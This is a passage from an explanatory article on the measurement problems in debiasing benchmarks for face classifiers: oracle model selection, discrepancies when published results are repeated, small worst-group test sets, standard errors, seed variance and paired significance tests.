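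Hwang and colleagues went further than tuning on validation labels and reported the best test accuracy each method reached, because most of the benchmarks have no unbiased validation set. They call this "oracle" model selection and say that earlier studies did the same. Selecting by test accuracy makes every method look better than it would in use, and it favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates a lot during training.

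### Repeating published results

With so many choices to make, two research groups can get very different results from the same method. Both Lee and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting images, and these are their conflicting accuracies:

| Method | Lee and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| EnD | 51.6 | 56.5 |
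| ReBias | 54.5 | 56.8 |
| LfF | 52.5 | 65.6 |
| DisEnt | 46.8 | 61.6 |

All five scores are higher in the second column, as expected with oracle selection, but the increases vary widely. DisEnt scores two points below ordinary training in one study and more than five points above it in the other. The studies also differ in training length and in how they set the learning rate, so the selection rule is only one possible cause.

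On the coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting images, Lee and colleagues report an unbiased accuracy of 21.6% for ReBias, while Hwang and colleagues report 71.4%. The two studies agree closely on ordinary training, at 34.6% and 35.7%. ReBias depends on a second network that can detect only colour and texture. A different choice of that network might explain the 50-point gap, but neither paper discusses the discrepancy.

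Reproduction is still a problem in 2026. Deng and colleagues reran several methods on the blond-hair task with two sizes of network, and list published worst-group accuracies beside their own:

| Method | ResNet-18, published | ResNet-18, rerun | ResNet-50, published | ResNet-50, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.9 | 43.9 | 47.7 | 49.1 |
| LfF | 43.3 | 58.7 | 77.2 | 55.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
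| DFR | 92.9 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| GroupDRO | 88.9 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 88.0 |

When rerun, LfF scores 21 points below its published result on the larger network and 15 points above it on the smaller one. The two published scores are 34 points apart, while the two reruns differ by less than three. Network size therefore probably doesn't explain the published difference, and tuning is a more likely explanation.

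Some of the other gaps may not be real. Vitry and colleagues report the same 81.1% for Just Train Twice and 88.9% for GroupDRO, but for a ResNet-50. They also report that DFR scores 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Deng and colleagues' table seems to list DFR's score for the wrong dataset, though they attribute its 12-point shortfall to a different network and a different way of fitting the head.

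An improvement is easier to report when the rerun baseline is weak. Adding Deng and colleagues' penalty to LfF on the ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy from 55.9% to 62.6%, still well below the 77.2% published for LfF without the penalty. Deng and colleagues say that their gains apply to their own implementations and don't show an advantage over the original methods.

Results can also disagree within a paper. In Deng and colleagues' main comparison, LfF with the penalty at strength 20 scores 61.7% on the ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs. In their test of different penalty strengths, one run of the same combination scores 82.8%. That run can't be one of the three, because their standard deviation is too small, so something about the training or selection must have been different. They say they chose checkpoints by worst-group accuracy for the main comparison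 and by average accuracy for the other test, but one would expect that difference to lower the second score.

The same test shows that the useful range of a setting can be narrow. DebiAN scored 66.5% without the penalty, 77.2% with the penalty at 20, and 46.7% with it at 30.

GroupDRO's result can depend on when training stops. Park and colleagues trained it to predict CelebA's "attractive" label, with gender as the bias attribute. With standard settings, the equalized odds difference was 21.3 points and accuracy was 76.3%. Early stopping cut the difference to 4.0 points but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. FSCL+ had a difference of 6.5 points and an accuracy of 79.1%, so by this measure it was much fairer than standard GroupDRO but less fair than the early-stopped version.

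### Networks, pretraining and image size

The choice between common network designs seems to matter less than tuning, at least for ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and an older design, VGG-16, on the same "attractive" task. The ResNet-18 had an equalized odds difference of 26.2 points with ordinary training and 5.2 with their method, and the VGG-16 had differences of 24.2 and 5.8. With ordinary training, Deng and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored about five points higher in the worst group than their ResNet-18.

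The effect of pretraining is harder to isolate on these benchmarks. Lee and colleagues trained their BFFHQ networks from random weights, whereas Hong and Yang started from ImageNet weights on UTKFace. Linear heads on CLIP features score highly, which suggests that pretraining can help a lot, but CLIP is also a much larger network. A clean test would repeat Lee and colleagues' BFFHQ experiment with the same ResNet-18, changing only the initial weights and retuning the learning rate.

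Image size varies just as much. Hong and Yang used 64 by 64 pixels, Park and colleagues 128 by 128, and Lee and colleagues 224 by 224, but none of them tested the same task at several sizes. Under the ideal-classifier model, size should matter. A small image may not show fine wrinkles, which are evidence of age, but long hair is visible at almost any size. Shrinking the BFFHQ photographs would then weaken the evidence for the target more than the evidence for the bias attribute, and the alignment gap would grow even with the same training faces.

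## How many conflicting faces does a score rest on?

The fewer test photographs a score is based on, the less precise it is. Vitry and colleagues count only 180 photographs of blond men in CelebA's test set. Blond men are usually the worst group on the blond-hair task, so a published worst-group accuracy is usually a network's accuracy on those 180 photographs.

BFFHQ's test set is more generous, with 1,000 conflicting faces, presumably 500 young men and 500 old women.

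Neither Hong and Yang nor Sarridis and colleagues give test-group sizes for UTKFace, so I can only estimate them roughly. The 1,346 girls in the training set for age are probably all the girls in the training pool, since there was no reason to discard any. If that pool was four fifths of the collection, as it seems to have been for CelebA, the remaining fifth has about 340 girls and perhaps a similar number of boys. Some of these may be in the validation set, so a test group of children probably has between 170 and 340 faces.

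The worst case is CelebA's heavy-makeup task. *Bias Mimicking* (2022), which introduced the BM method listed in an earlier table, reports that Hong and Yang's test set has only nine photographs of men with heavy makeup. In four of them, it was impossible to tell by eye whether the makeup was heavy. Three of the other five show the same person from different angles.

Misclassifying one of these nine photographs lowers its group's accuracy by 11 points, conflicting accuracy by 5.6 and unbiased accuracy by 2.8. The seven training methods that Hong and Yang compared on this task have unbiased accuracies between 74.3% and 78.6%, a range equivalent to about one and a half photographs. The labels are also doubtful. When three annotators saw pairs of photographs and picked the one with heavy makeup, they disagreed with CelebA's labels 32.3% of the time. *Bias Mimicking* drops the task as unreliable,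 which seems right.

### The binomial standard error

Suppose that a network would get a share p of all blond men right, if someone could test it on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. Score each photograph 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

1. The average score is p.
2. The variance of one score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).
3. For the average of n independent photographs, the variance is p(1 − p)/n.
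4. The standard error is the square root of that, √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way.

| Test group | Accuracy | Photographs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men, ordinary training | 45 | 180 | 3.7 | ±7.3 |
| Blond men, a good debiasing method | 88 | 180 | 2.4 | ±4.7 |
| A UTKFace group of plausible size | 78 | 250 | 2.6 | ±5.1 |
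| BFFHQ's conflicting faces | 50 | 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| Non-blond women | 95 | 9,767 | 0.2 | ±0.4 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many photographs. To measure an accuracy of 45% to within two percentage points, a test would need about 2,400 photographs of blond men, and CelebA has only about 1,750 in its training, validation and test sets combined.

The formula is an approximation that works badly for very small groups. If a network classifies five of the nine men with makeup correctly, the Wilson interval, a better method, puts its true accuracy between 27% and 81%.

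It also assumes that the photographs are independent, which is doubtful for CelebA because it has about 20 photographs per person. Suppose that each blond man appeared four times and that results for two photographs of the same man had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would then be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large, and the ±7.3 points would become ±10.

Averaging over groups narrows the confidence interval. When accuracy on blond men is 45%, the 95% interval is about ±3.6 points for conflicting accuracy and ±1.8 points for unbiased accuracy, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 180 blond men. The alignment gap adds and subtracts the same four accuracies as unbiased accuracy but divides by two instead of four, so its standard error is always twice as large.

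### Training again and testing again

Papers on these benchmarks usually report the spread of scores across three training runs with different random seeds, all tested on the same photographs. This spread shows how much the score would change if we trained the network again, whereas the binomial standard error estimates how much it would change if we tested on other people.

Deng and colleagues report the spread over three seeds for the blond-hair task. The last column here assumes that blond men were the worst group each time:

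| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | Standard error from 180 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Ordinary training, with the penalty | 54.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| GroupDRO, with the penalty | 88.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

GroupDRO's accuracy on blond men, reported as 86.3 ± 0.5, is not known to within a point, because all three networks were tested on the same 180 men. If these men happen to be unusually easy to classify, all three scores are too high, and averaging them doesn't help.

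Three runs give a very uncertain estimate of the spread across seeds. If the scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 3.1.

In other cases, the training seeds can matter more than the test set. On UTKFace, with age as the bias attribute, *Bias Mimicking* reports a conflicting accuracy of 47.1 ± 0.3 for ordinary training and 69.8 ± 6.8 for undersampling, which discards training images until the groups are equally large. Both methods were tested on the same photographs, so test-sampling error can't explain why the spread is so much larger for undersampling. It is larger because undersampling produces networks whose accuracy varies much more from seed to seed.

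In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a study of speech recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) separate the two sources of error. They adapted the same speech model with six seeds and compared its error rates across groups of speakers. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the range over seeds was 4.68 points, while the 95% interval from resampling one run's test recordings was 1.76 points wide.

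They then enlarged a second test set, of different accents, from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation over seeds hardly changed (1.27 before and 1.22 after), because more test data can't make training more repeatable.

The usual validation score didn't reveal this variation either. The six runs' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but differed by up to 8.57 points on one of the other test collections, where the run with the best validation score did worst. The choice of seed mattered less with about twice as much, and more varied, training data. These are speech models, and their test groups were much larger than 180, so the finding that seeds dominate doesn't carry over to blond men in CelebA.

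Ginjala and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that two single runs should differ by more than 2.77 standard deviations before anyone reads much into the difference. The difference between two runs has √2 times the standard deviation of one run, and 1.96 × √2 is 2.77. For ordinary training in the table above, the threshold is 3.3 points, before allowing for test-sampling error.

The opposite mistake is to treat a score as certain because every seed gives the same result. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems that make predictions about people, repeated its analysis with 20 seeds and found almost no variation. Among 4,168 people over 35, the system gave a positive prediction for 91.2% with every seed. A different sample of 4,168 people would still give a slightly different figure, and the 95% interval is about ±0.9 points. Among the age groups, only the smallest, with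 778 people, had results that varied between seeds.

*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) addresses the two questions with separate experiments on tabular data. The first fits a new classifier to each sample of 1,000 people and recalculates the fairness scores. The second trains one classifier and tests it on repeated samples of 1,000. Researchers could repeat the second experiment on face benchmarks with almost no extra computation, because it needs no further training.

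### Why the lowest score is too low

Worst-group accuracy has an extra problem because it is the minimum of several noisy numbers. Suppose that a network is equally accurate on boys and women, and that each measured accuracy, X and Y, has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. The lower of the two is

min(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 − |X − Y|/2

The first term is right on average. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of s√2, so its average absolute value is 2s/√π, and half of that is s/√π, or 0.56s. The lower score is therefore 0.56 standard errors too low on average, even though neither measurement is biased.

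If four groups have the same true accuracy and the same number of photographs, the expected worst-group accuracy is 1.03 standard errors below the true accuracy. With 250 photographs per group and a true accuracy of 78%, it would be about 75.3%. On CelebA, only the blond men have a large standard error, so for a network with a true accuracy of 88% in every group, the expected worst-group accuracy would be only about one point lower.

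Averaging worst-group accuracy over seeds doesn't remove this bias, because each run's minimum is already too low. The bias also varies by method. It is close to zero for ordinary training on CelebA, where blond men are so far behind the other groups that chance hardly ever changes which group is worst. It is largest for a method that makes the groups equally accurate, so worst-group accuracy slightly understates the benefit of evening out the groups.

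The problem grows with the number of groups. With 64 equally accurate groups, the lowest score would be about 2.3 standard errors too low. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which creates groups by changing the style of photographs, chose models by the average score of the three worst groups instead of the score of the single worst. With many groups, this produced fairer models on every dataset except one of dogs. With four groups, it made no significant difference, since the average of the worst three is close to the average of all four.

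### Comparing two networks on the same photographs

Two networks that are tested on the same 180 men share the luck of the draw, so a comparison between them can be more precise than either score. The photographs that both networks get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better. Only the disagreements do. Here are two hypothetical cases in which network A gets 144 men right (80.0%) and network B gets 155 right (86.1%):

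| | Similar errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 141 | 124 |
| Only A right | 3 | 20 |
| Only B right | 14 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 22 | 5 |
| p-value | 0.013 | 0.16 |

The separate 95% intervals are 74% to 86% for A and 81% to 91% for B, and they overlap in both cases. McNemar's test uses only the two middle rows, where the networks disagree. If the networks were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 17 tosses would split 14 to 3 or more unevenly about 1.3% of the time. A split of 31 to 20 is much less surprising. The paired test therefore helps when two networks mostly fail on the same faces, but not when their errors are unrelated.

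A paired bootstrap does the same job for scores that combine several groups:

1. Draw photographs at random from each group, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original group.
2. Score both networks on this sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

If some people appear in more than one photograph, it is better to draw people and include all their photographs than to draw photographs individually. Comparing two training methods, rather than two particular networks, also requires training several networks with each method and drawing from those runs.

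None of the face studies discussed here publishes the number of disagreements, but the accuracies alone can sometimes rule out a significant difference. If B is right on k more men than A, the p-value is smallest when B is also right wherever A is right, and it is then 2 × (1/2)^k. This first falls below 0.05 at k = 6. So on 180 men, a difference of less than 3.3 points between two networks cannot be significant at the 5% level.

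The penalty adds 1.7 points to GroupDRO, which amounts to three more men classified correctly. For a typical pair of runs, the p-value can't be below 0.25, however similar the two runs' errors are. The spread over seeds doesn't make the gain convincing either. Of the six gains that Deng and colleagues report for the smaller network on this task, five are below 3.3 points. Combining the runs photograph by photograph could detect somewhat smaller differences, but that requires the individual predictions.

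The sixth gain, for ordinary training, is from 43.9% to 54.6%, or about 19 men. The two intervals also overlap here (37% to 51% and 47% to 62%), but the difference would be significant under McNemar's test unless the two networks gave different answers for roughly half of the men or more. Two networks with the same design and mostly the same training should differ less often than that, so this improvement is probably real.

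The UTKFace leaderboard looks weaker by this standard. With age as the bias attribute, the best unbiased accuracy has risen by only 1.6 points since 2021. If each test group has 250 faces, the old and new best scores each have a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points, and the difference between them would be 16 faces out of 1,000. Each network gets around 200 faces wrong, and the difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if they disagreed on fewer than about 67, which would require them to get mostly the same faces wrong.
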